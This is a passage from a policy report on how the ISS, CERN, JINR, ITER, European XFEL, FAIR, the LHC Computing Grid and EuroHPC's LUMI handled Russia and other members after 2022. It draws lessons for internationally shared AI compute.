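The risk of re-entry is also a possible reason for Russia to stay beyond 2028. NASA plans to launch its deorbit vehicle in 2029, so a Russian departure in 2028 would have left a gap with neither the vehicle nor reliable Russian help. But this risk does not explain why Russia would keep a crew there and continue research. The plan Bakanov described in 2025, to stop normal operations in 2028 and then begin bringing the station down, would also have addressed the danger. According to Vesti.ru's *МКС может быть затоплена в 2031-2032 годах*, he said in October 2026 that the United States had asked to move the date to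 2030, with the station coming down in 2031 or 2032.

#### Which explanation fits best

Mutual dependence best explains why Russia stayed in 2022 and 2023, when relations collapsed almost everywhere else in space. Russia's lack of another station better explains the departure dates it has announced. The danger of re-entry probably strengthened the case for staying, while prestige, jobs and friendships between engineers seem to have mattered less.

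The two strongest explanations reinforce each other. Russia's ISS modules are a more effective hostage because Russia has no second station, and it would lose much less by abandoning them if it had one. The clearest test would come if Russia had its own working station while the ISS was still flying. The United States would still find it hard to operate the ISS without Russia, but Russia might no longer value its modules enough to stay.

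### The costs of depending on each other

Williamson's theory explains why neither side carries out a threat to leave: each depends on the other. But that dependence also makes the threat useful. Rogozin could frighten people by talking about the station falling only because Russia had the engines that keep it in orbit.

Dependence also did not stop Russia from endangering the station. In November 2021, three months before the invasion, Russia tested a weapon by destroying one of its own satellites. The test created at least 1,500 trackable pieces of debris, and the station's crew, including the Russians, had to shelter in their spacecraft. Either the Russian military did not consider the station, or it thought the test was worth the risk. Parts of a government can be indifferent to a shared facility even when the government has a large stake in it.

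#### The leak in Zvezda

The air leak that led to the June dispute is in a small chamber at the back of Zvezda, between the main part of the module and a docking port. NASA noticed in September 2019 that the station was losing air faster than usual. The crew eventually found a 22 mm crack, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of the International Space Station* (2021). NASA's structural models had suggested that such cracks should not occur. By the end of 2021 the crew had found at least six cracks, according to The Insider's *«Роскосмос» законсервирует переходную камеру на модуле «Звезда»*.

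The leak grew worse in early 2024, and NASA gave it the highest rating in its risk-tracking system. Roscosmos was confident that it could close the hatch to the chamber before the leak became too severe, but the two agencies could not agree on what leak rate would be too severe.

As an agreed precaution, Russia keeps the chamber closed except when moving cargo, and the crew closes the hatch between the Russian and American segments whenever the chamber is open, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *ASAP Worries About ISS, GAO Wonders What Comes Next* (2026).

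In January 2026 NASA reported that the leaks had stopped, but they returned in May. On 5 June the leak rate doubled to about two pounds of air a day, according to *Astronauts take shelter as air leaks worsen on International Space Station* (2026), a Reuters article in the South China Morning Post. Roscosmos said that it had found two leaks and that the crew was in no immediate danger.

Rambler's *В NASA предсказали будущее российского модуля МКС* relays the most detailed account of the dispute, which comes from anonymous NASA sources who spoke to the American journalist Eric Berger. By their account, Roscosmos told NASA on 4 June that it planned to use a drill to reach the leak. NASA threatened to put its astronauts in Crew Dragon, partly to show the world that it disagreed. The next day the cosmonauts arrived with a saw instead, intending to cut through a structural bracket. NASA feared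 that this could depressurize the chamber and ordered five people into the capsule: three Americans, a French astronaut and Fedyaev.

Roscosmos did not go ahead with the cut, and the five came out about two hours later. The story may be slanted, since NASA officials had an interest in making Roscosmos look reckless. Billings (2026), in *Astronauts take shelter on the International Space Station due to air leaks*, writes that the order may have resulted from a misunderstanding between the two control centres. The astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell told him that the crew was probably not in imminent danger, because the station had plenty of air to replace what leaked. But McDowell also thought there was a small chance a crack could suddenly grow and destroy the station.

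The choice of who sheltered suggests that NASA took the danger seriously. Chris Williams had arrived on a Soyuz under the seat exchange, so if Crew Dragon had left, he could have stayed behind as the American needed to operate the station. NASA put him in Crew Dragon with the others, even though the capsule normally carries four people. Under an emergency plan that NASA made after the 2022 Soyuz leak, a fifth would travel without a helmet or a life support connection. If the capsule had left, two Russians would have been alone on the station.

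NASA sets the station's overall safety requirements, but Russia owns Zvezda and its cosmonauts had the tools for the repair. NASA officials could argue, appeal to public opinion or move their own people, but they apparently could not order the cosmonauts to stop. Separate ownership left one partner in charge of a repair that could have endangered all of them.

#### Closing the chamber

The agencies seem to have settled the argument by abandoning the chamber. According to The Insider, the launch analyst Georgy Trishkin said in October that NASA had pressed Roscosmos into sealing it. On 29 October Bakanov denied that Roscosmos planned to seal it and said the chamber was working as before.

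It was Zvezda's turn to receive a Progress cargo ship in November, but Progress MS-36 docked at Rassvet, a module that usually receives crewed Soyuz capsules, according to Kommersant's *Грузовой корабль «Прогресс МС-36» с «Теледроидом» пристыковался к МКС*. Before the launch, Zak's *Progress MS-36 first to avoid unload through Zvezda* described a plan to unload the ship at another module and then move it to the port behind Zvezda's leaking chamber, with the hatches closed. That port is the best place from which to raise the station's orbit because it lines up the ship's engines with the station's main axis.

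If Roscosmos follows this plan, Russia will lose a convenient place to unload cargo, but the station will keep getting the reboosts it needs. Both agencies needed Progress to keep flying, so they had a reason to look for a solution even while they disagreed about how dangerous the leak was.

#### The strike on the Soyuz factory

The United States also depends on things that Roscosmos cannot control. *Ukraine Strikes Rocket Factory Critical to Russia's Space Program* (Lapointe, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian missile strike in August 2026 damaged the factory in Samara that assembles Soyuz rockets. These rockets carry crews and cargo to the ISS but also launch Russian military satellites, so Ukraine had good reason to attack the factory.

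The November cargo flight went ahead, though its rocket had reached Baikonur before the strike. If the damage delays later rockets, NASA will have to deal with the consequences of an attack by a country the United States has helped to arm. Members that rely on a partner's factories also take on some of the risks of that partner's wars.

### Attempts to depend on each other less

Both countries have tried to make themselves less vulnerable. Russia's main effort is its planned station. The United States has focused on replacing the services Russia provides, starting with transport. Crew Dragon ended NASA's reliance on Soyuz seats, and American cargo ships have since taken on some reboosts. Northrop Grumman's Cygnus carried out its first regular reboost in June 2022, and SpaceX's cargo Dragon raised the station's orbit for the first time in November 2024. In 2025 a Dragon arrived with extra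 engines and propellant for reboosts.

American reboosts mainly weaken Russia's threats to leave, because they make it easier for the United States to carry on without Russia. They do not make leaving easier for Russia, whose modules still need American power. A separate Russian station would give Russia less to lose by leaving and could make its threats more believable. If both efforts succeed, the partners will depend on each other much less by 2030 than they did in 2022.

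As NASA has become less dependent on Russia, it has become more dependent on SpaceX. In 2024 SpaceX's Falcon 9 was the only American rocket available to take crew or cargo to the station. It failed that July. SpaceX resumed flights two weeks later, but a long grounding would have left NASA relying on Russia's Soyuz and Progress again.

#### Bringing the station down

The original plan for the end of the station depended entirely on Russia, because three Russian Progress ships would push the station into an empty part of the Pacific Ocean. NASA and its partners later decided that this would not give them enough control, so in June 2024 NASA hired SpaceX to build a deorbit vehicle based on its Dragon spacecraft. The contract is worth $843 million, excluding the launch.

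Bringing the station down will still require Russia, even with the American vehicle. The descent takes nearly three years, mostly through natural loss of altitude, and Russian ships have to control the station's attitude and adjust its orbit along the way. The American vehicle then provides the final push. In July 2024, NASA and Roscosmos also signed an agreement on what each would do if they had to bring the station down early, and that plan relies on Russian propulsion too.

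The deorbit vehicle may well be late. NASA's schedule allowed about five and a half years from contract to launch. The Inspector General called this unrealistic, because NASA's major spaceflight programmes have taken eight and a half years on average. At that pace the vehicle would not launch until the end of 2032, and the station would have to stay in orbit until then. NASA would need Russia to agree to another extension, and it would have few alternatives if Russia refused.

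## Full members, guests and members through another body

The space station depends on Russian engines, and its treaty gives the partners no way to expel Russia. It is therefore impossible to tell from the station alone which mattered more in keeping Russia a partner after 2022, but comparing it with other facilities helps.

When Russia invaded Ukraine, it was taking part in four other large facilities on different terms. At CERN it had guest status, which allowed it to participate without full membership under a fixed-term agreement. At ITER it was, and still is, one of seven full members. In Germany it was a shareholder in European XFEL, an X-ray laser, and FAIR, a particle accelerator centre. Of the four, only CERN formally ended its relationship with Russia.

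### CERN's break with Russia

Russia was never a member state of CERN. Soviet institutes began formal cooperation with the laboratory in 1967, and Russia later became an observer in recognition of its contributions to the Large Hadron Collider, according to CERN Courier's *Council decides new measures for Russia and Belarus* (2022). Those contributions included detector parts made from more than a million brass shell casings that the Soviet Navy had kept since the Second World War. Before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, about 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024).

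Their work rested on a cooperation agreement between CERN and Russia. Such agreements normally run for five years and renew automatically for another five unless one side gives written notice at least six months before the end. CERN could therefore end the relationship by giving notice in time, without showing that Russia had broken any rule.

#### From suspension to expiry

On 8 March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations with Russian institutions. On 25 March it condemned the Russian institutes that had publicly supported the invasion and stopped admitting new people from Russian institutions. CERN Council's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022) records that the council also endorsed the management's halt to exchanges of money, materials and staff.

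The council also considered suspending the cooperation agreement and asked for an analysis of the effects. In June it instead declared that it intended to end the agreements with Russia and its ally Belarus when they expired in 2024, but said it might decide otherwise if the situation in Ukraine changed. Scientists already working at CERN could stay until then, and the experiments had more than two years to hand their tasks to others.

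On 15 December 2023, CERN made its final decision to end cooperation with Belarus on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November 2024 (CERN, 2023). This applied to institutions, not nationalities, so a Russian physicist employed by a German university could continue working with CERN.

The vote may have been close. CERN does not publish how its members vote, but *Concerning CERN*, an article by the Russian science outlet T-invariant that Meduza republished, cites a report in The Geneva Observer that Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland abstained. CERN had 23 member states at the time, so at most 17 could have voted in favour. The decision needed 16 votes if it required two thirds of all member states.

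#### What the break cost

By September 2024 fewer than 500 scientists still worked with CERN through Russian institutes, out of a community of about 17,000. A CERN spokesman said in Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties* (2024) that about 90 others had moved to institutes elsewhere and could continue. Many of the rest had lived near Geneva for years and would lose their visas. CERN helped people find new employers, giving priority to those essential for running the accelerator or the experiments. It also tried to help scientists who had signed statements against the Russian government and could not safely go home. About 100 doctoral students had to leave but kept their access to CERN's data for a year.

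CERN lost little money. Russia had paid about CHF 2.3 million a year, or 4.5 percent of the cost of running the collider's experiments. It had also promised equipment for the upgrade, which the spokesman valued at CHF 40 million and CERN's research director, Joachim Mnich, at CHF 50 million. The higher figure is about 4 percent of what CERN's members pay in a year. The spokesman expected no delay to the upgrade. Mnich thought the experiments had mostly passed on the Russians' knowledge, but he acknowledged that science might suffer in some cases.

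The break hurt Russian physicists, but at least one powerful official in Moscow welcomed it. Mikhail Kovalchuk is president of the Kurchatov Institute, a large state nuclear research centre, and his brother is a long-time friend of Vladimir Putin. He said most of the Russian specialists at CERN were Kurchatov employees and called their return "basically a gift". In February 2026 the president of the Russian Academy of Sciences, Gennady Krasnikov, told the news agency RIA Novosti that a programme to find jobs for physicists back from CERN would start that year. Ending access was therefore a weak way to put pressure on the Russian government, if that was what CERN's members hoped to do.

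### The exception for Dubna

CERN kept one link with Russian science, through the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, north of Moscow. JINR dates from 1956 and was once nicknamed the "Soviet CERN". Several hundred of the 1,000 scientists who worked at CERN before the war belonged to it. JINR is legally an international organisation and has its own agreement with CERN, so the end of Russia's agreement did not affect it.

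In practice JINR is mostly Russian. Russia provides nearly 80 percent of its budget and 93 percent of its employees, Physics Today reports. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works on one of CERN's main experiments, says that JINR cooperates with at least 78 Russian institutes under Western or Japanese sanctions. She and others wanted CERN to cut its link with JINR too. Those who wanted to keep the link, such as the German physicist Hannes Jung, thought it would be a useful channel after the war.

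In June 2024, a week after Putin visited Dubna, CERN's council voted on whether to end the agreement. According to T-invariant's article, 13 of the 23 member states voted to end it, three short of the required two thirds. A vote in March had also fallen short, and Germany's abstention was decisive. The agreement renews automatically unless one side gives notice, so the failed vote extended it for another five years, to January 2030.

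JINR kept its place because the agreement continued by default. If renewal had required the votes of two thirds of the members, the agreement would have expired, because no more than ten states can have been in favour. For a guest, the rule that applies when neither side has the required majority may matter more than the length of the agreement.

JINR kept only restricted access to CERN. Existing work can continue, but CERN will not start new projects with JINR, and only scientists who were already involved can take part. Kovalchuk has also forbidden staff of the Kurchatov Institute and its affiliates to join JINR as a way back into CERN, calling that route a Western scheme to exploit Russian science. Since no one new can join, the group of participating scientists will shrink as its members retire.

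JINR is still operating and had 15 member states at its 70th anniversary in March 2026, according to 360.ru's *Объединенный институт ядерных исследований отпраздновал 70-летие* (2026), one fewer than Physics Today counted in 2024. Ukraine imposed sanctions on the institute in August 2025. Scientists from France, Germany, Italy and other EU countries still sit on its governing committees, according to Physics World's *Joint Institute for Nuclear Research deeply embedded in Russia’s military efforts*.

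### Russia in ITER since 2022

The ITER treaty has no expulsion clause, and the other members cannot add one without Russia's approval. In May 2025 three members of the European Parliament asked what the European Commission would do to end Russia's participation. The energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, confirmed that Russia could not be excluded, according to Leave Russia's *International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor*. In TASS's *West unable to exclude Russia from ITER project*, Leonid Khimchenko, deputy director of the Russian agency for ITER, gave the same reason why Russia, which had lost its place at CERN, would not lose its place at ITER.

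Even if a treaty has no expulsion clause, under the general law of treaties the other parties can jointly suspend or end it with a member that has seriously violated it. But the violation has to be of that treaty, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine did not break any obvious promise in the ITER Agreement. China and India would also have had to agree, and neither has joined the sanctions against Russia.

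#### What Russia has delivered

Russia must supply ITER with 25 systems. The largest single component is a ring-shaped magnet nine metres across, which sits at the top of the reactor and helps shape the hot gas inside. It was due to leave St Petersburg in May 2022, but the EU had closed its ports to Russian ships, and the magnet did not leave until 1 November (Euronews, 2022). It reached the site on 10 February 2023 (ITER Organization, *Russian coil delivered*, 2023).

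Russia has also delivered superconductors and four gyrotron complexes, which heat the fuel with powerful microwaves, according to Atom Media's *Russia Delivers Key Equipment for the ITER International Fusion Reactor*. Atom Media, a Russian nuclear industry site, says the deliveries are on time, which is hard to reconcile with the magnet's six-month wait. Science|Business reports that the EU's auditors have warned of delays to ITER from the war and that sanctions on transport have slowed deliveries of Russian parts.

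ITER has since come to rely on Russia for more equipment. The revised plan for the reactor calls for much more microwave heating, with 48 gyrotrons at the start of operation and another 24 for the first runs on the full fuel mixture. Russia was originally to supply eight. In 2025, Russia and Japan each won a contract for 20 more, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *ITER gyrotron installation advances*. If Russia delivers them all, it will have supplied 28 of the 72, far above its 9.1 percent share of the construction costs. ITER's members could treat the magnet as an earlier commitment they had to honor, but Russia received this order three years into the war.

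Political contact has continued too. In July 2026 Russia's science minister, Valery Falkov, toured the ITER site with a delegation of 20 that included JINR's director. A group from the Kurchatov Institute had come the day before to discuss a cooperation agreement the institute had signed with ITER in June (ITER Organization, *Member visit*, 2026). CERN had cut all ties with the Kurchatov Institute less than two years earlier. Russians made up 8.5 percent of ITER's staff in 2024, more than twice the American share (ITER Organization, 2025).

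#### The payment that bounced

Russia has had more trouble delivering money than hardware. ITER asked it for €39 million in cash for 2024, and €22.7 million of this was still unpaid at the end of the year. Russia was the only member with cash outstanding, as it had been a year earlier, when it owed €8.5 million.

Russia tried to pay the €22.7 million in December 2024, but the transfer failed. The ITER Organization's *2024 Financial Report* (2025) says it failed "for compliance reasons" and that the money was expected early in 2025. Most likely, a bank stopped the transfer because of sanctions. ITER holds its money mainly in French banks, and a bank has more to lose from wrongly accepting a Russian payment, which may bring a large fine, than from wrongly rejecting one.

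Contributions of hardware do not require a bank transfer. In 2024, ITER credited Russia with €5.8 million of hardware, slightly more than it credited to Japan. By the end of that year, Russia had earned 7.4 percent of all the hardware credit ITER had given, compared with 6.1 percent for the United States. A Russian also sat on the board that audited ITER's accounts.

#### The exemption from sanctions

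EU sanctions law allows Russia to remain in ITER. According to an early report by Science|Business, no EU sanctions applied to fusion technology in March 2022. That November, as the magnet was leaving St Petersburg, Research Professional News ran the headline *France-based fusion project is technically exempt from sanctions over the war*. However, the EU has excluded Russian public institutions from its own research programmes, according to Digi24's *Moscova rămâne în proiectul ITER, în ciuda sancțiunilor europene*.

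The late magnet and the failed payment suggest the exemption is less useful than it sounds. It protects cooperation at ITER itself, but the project also depends on ports, shipping companies and banks. A government that wants a sanctioned partner to keep contributing would have to make sure these organizations can deal with that partner too.

The arrangement has become awkward for the EU, which now treats fusion as a strategic priority but relies on Russian expertise for it, according to Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026). European Pravda's *Why Russia still cooperates with Europeans in the nuclear sector* (2026) argues that ITER gives Russia access to advanced technology with possible military uses, and that the organisation's legal immunities make sanctions harder to enforce. It also argues that, in wartime, the claim that cooperation cannot be restricted is unconvincing.

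### European XFEL and FAIR

Two facilities in Germany stopped working with Russia without expelling it, which supports part of that criticism. Each is a company under German law set up by a treaty, and the countries that signed it hold the shares through research bodies or state companies.

European XFEL fires extremely short X-ray flashes through 3.4 km of tunnels between Hamburg and neighbouring Schenefeld. Researchers use the flashes to study molecules and film chemical reactions. Russia was one of its most important backers. Britain pulled out in 2009, and Spain and Italy reduced their contributions. These losses and rising costs left a gap of €150 million. Russia then promised another €50 million, bringing its total to about €300 million, according to Physics World. Britain's €30 million had been about 2.8 percent of the cost, so Russia's contribution was more than a quarter.

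T-invariant's *Non-free laser on free electrons* recounts how Russian researchers lost the chance to work at the laser after the invasion of Ukraine, despite Russia's funding. Yet the German science news service idw still lists Russia among the 12 countries in the treaty, along with Britain, which had left and returned.

FAIR, in Darmstadt, was still under construction when the war in Ukraine began, and Russian institutes were making components for its accelerators and experiments. Their contracts have since been cancelled. But Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, remains a shareholder, and the treaty and the company agreement are still valid. According to FAIR's website, independent lawyers found no grounds for excluding Russia under international or company law.

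The financial damage is harder to estimate than at CERN. FAIR probably suffered more than European XFEL, because it had to find other manufacturers for parts of an unfinished machine. European XFEL had been running since 2017 and had already spent Russia's money on the tunnels and magnets.

Common ownership puts a country that pays early at a disadvantage. Russia's €300 million had become a working laser in Germany that the other members could use without Russia. This made it a poor hostage in Williamson's sense, unlike Russia's modules on the space station.

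Russia's position at ITER may weaken in the same way. The magnet is already in France, and ITER can use it regardless of relations with Russia. Russia's bargaining power comes from the parts it has yet to deliver, the experts who know how to maintain them, and its vetoes. Once the reactor is complete, Russia's remaining bargaining power may come mostly from its vetoes.

### Status or dependence

| Facility | Russia's status in 2022 | Who owns the facility | Dependence on Russia | What happened |
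|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISS | Full treaty partner | Each partner owns its parts | Very high | Russia remains a partner and operates its segment |
| ITER | Full member | International organisation | High until the last parts arrive | Russia remains a member and delivers parts; a cash payment failed |
| European XFEL | Treaty member and shareholder | Company owned by its members' representatives | Low; the laser was already running | Russia remains in the treaty; its researchers lost access |
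| FAIR | Treaty member and shareholder | Company owned by its members' representatives | Moderate; Russian institutes were making parts | Russia remains a shareholder; its contracts are cancelled |
| CERN | Observer with a five-year agreement | International organisation, of which Russia was not a member | Low | Cooperation ended on 30 November 2024 |
| CERN, through JINR | International organisation with a five-year agreement | As above | Low | The agreement renewed, with no new projects or people |

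Russia kept its formal place in all four facilities where it was a party to the treaty and lost it in the one where it was a guest. But a formal place gives a country little by itself. At FAIR, for example, Russia remains a shareholder, though its institutes have lost their contracts to make parts.

Dependence on Russia better explains where cooperation continued. ITER and the space station both needed things from Russia that they could not easily get elsewhere, and both kept working with it. European XFEL did not need Russia to operate. FAIR fits this explanation least well, because it gave up Russian components while it was still under construction. Its managers may have thought they could find other suppliers, or they may have had little choice politically.

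Full membership seems to make a country hard to remove, and a facility's dependence on that country seems to give the other partners a reason to keep working with it. The cases cannot fully confirm this, because none includes a guest that the facility could not run without. If CERN had needed Russia to operate its magnets, the council might well have let the agreement renew.

#### Other explanations

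Geography explains the results almost as well. Facilities run mostly by European governments stopped working with Russia, while the two with large non-European members did not. All but one of CERN's members are European, and most of them belong to the EU or NATO. European XFEL and FAIR are in Germany and have mainly European members. At ITER, China and India would have opposed a break with Russia regardless of the treaty's terms.

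But geography does not explain why the EU made exceptions for ITER in its sanctions. The reactor is in France and the EU pays almost half of its construction costs, so European governments could have made Russian participation very difficult without asking China or India. Instead they helped it continue, presumably because they wanted the Russian parts. Their decision is the best reason to think that dependence mattered at ITER.

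European Pravda's argument also has limits. Jørgensen is right that ITER cannot exclude Russia, but the German cases show that a facility can stop working with a member it cannot expel, so his answer does not settle whether ITER should keep accepting Russian parts. If ITER refused them, it would need another source for each one, and the council cannot reassign a component without the consent of the members involved, including Russia. ITER would probably have to buy replacements with cash it does not have.

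Timing also helped CERN, because its agreement with Russia happened to expire less than three years after the invasion. The council could therefore leave without breaking a commitment. If the agreement had renewed in January 2022, the council would have had to cancel it early or wait until 2027. CERN also used the remaining time to reduce its dependence on Russia further, by finding new employers for the people who were hardest to replace.

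Cramer argues in *Russia’s invasion has upended the politics of Europe’s largest research facilities* that the war has eroded the political foundations of Europe's large research collaborations, and that governments are rethinking the strategic role of these collaborations. If she is right, the next facility may have stricter rules for admitting and removing members, and the treatment of Russia after 2022 will be a poor guide to it.

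### Britain and Switzerland lose ITER

Britain took part in ITER through Euratom and was never a member in its own right. It left Euratom together with the EU in January 2020, and its participation in ITER ended with the transition period at the end of that year. Russia, which is a member in its own right, has kept its seat since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which the EU and Britain both oppose.

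CERN is independent of the EU, and Britain is a member in its own right. Leaving the EU did not affect Britain's vote, contribution or right to remain a member.

Under its trade agreement with the EU, Britain could rejoin ITER by associating with Euratom's research programme, but a dispute over trade rules for Northern Ireland delayed this for more than two years. When the two sides settled Britain's return to the EU's main research programme in September 2023, the British government decided not to rejoin Euratom's and promised up to £650 million for its own fusion programme instead. The government said British fusion researchers and companies preferred this. By then they had spent almost three years outside ITER and had begun to make other plans. Britain was still open to other European projects, and joined the EU's supercomputing programme the following year.

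Britain could also apply to join ITER directly. But the council would have to admit it unanimously, which would give Russia a veto.

Switzerland's case shows that being named in a treaty can do little to secure a country's place in a project. Article 21 of the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* extends the agreement to Switzerland, but as a country "participating in the Euratom fusion programme". In May 2021 the Swiss government ended talks with the EU on a broad agreement, in a dispute unrelated to fusion. The EU then declined to renew Switzerland's association with its research programmes, so Switzerland lost its part in ITER.

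In November 2025, after relations improved, Switzerland and the EU signed an agreement on research and education programmes that let Switzerland back into ITER from January 2026. The ITER Agreement did not require a council vote on this, so Russia had no say. Switzerland had been out for five years, during which Swiss companies could not compete for European ITER contracts on the old terms.

Neither departure did much harm to ITER's finances. The EU owes its 45.5 percent of the construction costs regardless of which countries participate through it, so the other members did not have to cover a missing British or Swiss share. For them, dealing with one European member is safer than dealing with 29 separate ones. The arrangement is riskier for a country that participates through the EU, because a dispute with the EU over an unrelated matter can end its participation in ITER.

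## Computing that countries already share

Governments already share computers in two large arrangements, which are closer precedents for shared AI compute than a reactor or a space station. The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG, or the Grid) links national computing centres that process data from CERN's collider. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, buys large machines with groups of countries. Each country in the Grid keeps its computers on its own territory, while the members of a EuroHPC project jointly fund one machine in one member's territory.

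### How the Grid divides the work

The Grid has more than 170 centres in 42 countries, according to *Supporting WLCG*, a page by EGI, a European federation of computing centres. WLCG reported that the centres had over a million processor cores between them in 2023.

The centres form tiers. Tier 0 is CERN's own data centre, which records the raw data from the detectors. The Tier 1 centres are large national facilities that each take an agreed share of the raw data, keep a permanent backup and reprocess the data when necessary. Tier 2 centres mostly run simulations and analyses. They belong to research institutions, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Serbia joins international group handling CERN's Large Hadron Collider*. *WLCG Technical Evolution toward HL-LHC* (Letts and Di Girolamo, 2025) explains that the experiments work out their own computing needs.

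A Tier 1 centre can span more than one country. Several Nordic computing centres jointly run one, and NordForsk's *Nordic WLCG Tier 1 facility Annual report 2025* describes its operations that year as stable.

### Pledges without legal force

The Grid has no common budget for computers. Each country's funding agency pays for its own centres and pledges processing and storage capacity every year. For 2026, the experiments were due to present preliminary requests to a board of funding agencies in October 2024 and final ones in April 2025. Centres enter their pledges for the following year each September and should have the equipment running by 1 April of that year, according to Campana (2024), in *WLCG status and news*.

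These pledges rest on a memorandum that each funding agency signs with CERN. LCG's *Draft MoU*, a 2004 version, says it is not legally binding. A planning paper by GridPP, the British part of the Grid, quotes other terms, under which members should stay for as long as the collider programme lasts but can leave with a year's notice. Those terms also require a departing centre to first find another site for its data and get the funding agencies' board to approve the move.

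The memorandum defines the work much more precisely than the penalties. While the collider is running, a Tier 1 centre must be able to accept data 99 percent of the time, averaged over the year, and must respond to an interruption within 12 hours. The memorandum counts a country's spending on its centre as an in-kind contribution to running the experiments.

GridPP wrote its paper while preparing for possible budget cuts from 2015. The British Tier 1 centre had the equivalent of 18 full-time staff and estimated that it needed at least about 15 to keep its promises. With seven, it would have had to stop most of its services. Britain could have formally remained a member with a centre that did little more than store data. GridPP argued that this would damage Britain's reputation and make it harder to join other long projects, including ITER. GridPP was defending its own funding, but reputation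 probably does much to hold the Grid together, since the memorandum provides little else that would.

WLCG has been slow to act against members that do nothing. In 2024 Campana reported that it had begun dealing with federations (groups of centres that pledge together) that had signed the memorandum but been inactive for many years. It asked one in Greece and one in Malaysia about their plans, then suspended their memberships, which neither was using.

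The Grid still seems to work well. Campana reported that data was reaching CERN's data centre without delay and that the network had capacity to spare. This is only indirect evidence of whether countries kept their pledges, because it concerns moving data rather than the processors and disks each country delivered. The experiments also make substantial use of computers that nobody has pledged, including commercial clouds, national supercomputers and volunteers' machines, which help cover any shortfalls.

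### What happened to the Russian centres

The Russian centres lost their place in two stages, beginning with EU sanctions. In August 2022 EGI's executive board resolved to suspend two of them, ITEP and IHEP, which the EU's sixth package of sanctions covered. EGI planned to remove both from its list of working sites, and they would need new certification if the sanctions ended (Ferrari, 2022, *EGI Federation response to 6th sanction package of the EC*).

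The second stage came at the end of November 2024, when CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russia also ended the Grid's memorandum with the country. Nothing changed for the remaining Russian sites until then. JINR stayed in the Grid under its own agreement with CERN. It still provides a Tier 1 centre for CMS, one of the four main experiments, and Tier 2 services for the other three.

The break was incomplete. WLCG's management said it could not forbid the experiments to use Russian computers informally, because it does not control which unpledged computers they use. It strongly discouraged such use as contrary to the spirit of CERN's decision. CERN could end Russia's official role in the Grid, but it would have needed each experiment's cooperation to stop Russian computers from processing data.

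New centres were joining the Grid at the same time. A Polish centre became a Tier 1 for the LHCb experiment in December 2023, and Serbia and Latvia signed the memorandum. A centre in Beijing also became a Tier 1 for LHCb in June 2024, which gave China a larger role in the Grid in the same year that Russia lost its role. The space station's partners, by contrast, never invited China to join.

### Why the Grid can lose a centre

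Collisions in the detectors are separate events, so one centre can process a batch of them without waiting for another centre. If a centre shuts down, its work can move elsewhere, though the physicists wait longer. The backups it holds are harder to replace, so a departing Tier 1 centre must arrange for its data to be stored elsewhere.

Losing a large centre would still disrupt the experiments. When GridPP wrote its paper, the British Tier 1 centre provided about 30 percent of LHCb's computing and storage worldwide, and 12.5 percent of the Tier 1 capacity of ATLAS, the largest experiment. If that centre had been lost, the rest of the Grid would have kept running, but GridPP expected the experiments to struggle to replace the capacity without slowing their work.

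This makes the Grid resilient, but joint use gives a country little reason to stay. A country that leaves keeps its computers and can use them for other work. Many already have other uses. The British centre's storage systems, for example, also served several other research facilities. By Williamson's reasoning, the computers are poor hostages because they still have value after a country leaves. Members stay for other reasons, mainly that their physicists want to take part in the experiments.

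Large AI models are harder to train across many separate sites because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Developers usually put the chips close together and connect them with very fast networks. A shared facility used mainly to run finished models could be spread out, more like the Grid, since different sites can answer different users' requests.

### EuroHPC and the LUMI supercomputer

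EuroHPC is a legal body whose members are the EU, more than 30 participating states and some private associations. It owns its largest supercomputers itself, which makes them commonly owned. The EU pays up to half the cost of buying and running each of these machines, and the countries in the machine's consortium pay the rest. For smaller machines, the EU pays up to 35 percent of the purchase price, and EuroHPC shares ownership with the host.

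LUMI, which opened in 2022 in Kajaani in northern Finland, is the best example of a machine that many countries bought together. Its consortium has 11 members: Finland, Belgium, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Iceland, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Sweden and Switzerland. LUMI cost a little over €200 million, including several years of operation. The EU paid half, Finland paid about a quarter and the other countries paid the rest.

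Computing time is allocated according to funding. EuroHPC controls half of it and awards it to researchers through competitions. The consortium countries divide the other half in proportion to what they paid, and each decides which of its own researchers can use its share. A country that covered 5 percent of the total cost gets about 5 percent of the computing time. This is simpler than the space station's system of exchanging laboratory time for robotics, and it gives members less to argue about once the machine is running.

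A share in LUMI is a right to use a machine in Kajaani, so if Belgium left, it would take no chips with it. Finland, as host, provides the building, the staff and the power connection. If Finland cut off the other members, they would immediately lose all their LUMI time and could do little except go to court. A Grid member that was cut off would still have the computers in its own building.

The consortium has also been less stable between machines than its record on LUMI suggests. Only six of the 11 countries (Finland, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland) joined the consortium for its planned successor, LUMI-AI. Sweden and the Netherlands are getting their own AI supercomputers. None of the countries that left had to give notice or pay an exit charge. Computers need replacing every few years, so members can leave by not helping to buy the next one.

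### Britain, Switzerland and other outsiders

Britain chose not to join EuroHPC in 2018, when it was still an EU member, and Brexit then made joining harder. It became a participating state in May 2024, a few months after it returned to Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. Its membership covers only activities funded through Horizon Europe. Britain does not take part in the Digital Europe Programme, which pays for much of EuroHPC's hardware.

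Switzerland lost its place in both EuroHPC and ITER because of its dispute with the EU, but it remained in the LUMI consortium and its researchers kept using the machine. It had paid for its share of LUMI directly, not through the EU. The agreement that let it back into ITER also made it possible for Switzerland to rejoin EuroHPC.

The rules are tighter for AI gigafactories, the much larger data centres that the EU now wants to build. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) requires a gigafactory to be in an EU member state, so Norway, Switzerland and Britain cannot host one. The company or body that represents the consortium must have its headquarters in the EU and be under European control. Foreign companies can join the consortium only if they meet the EU's security conditions or their country has an agreement with the EU.

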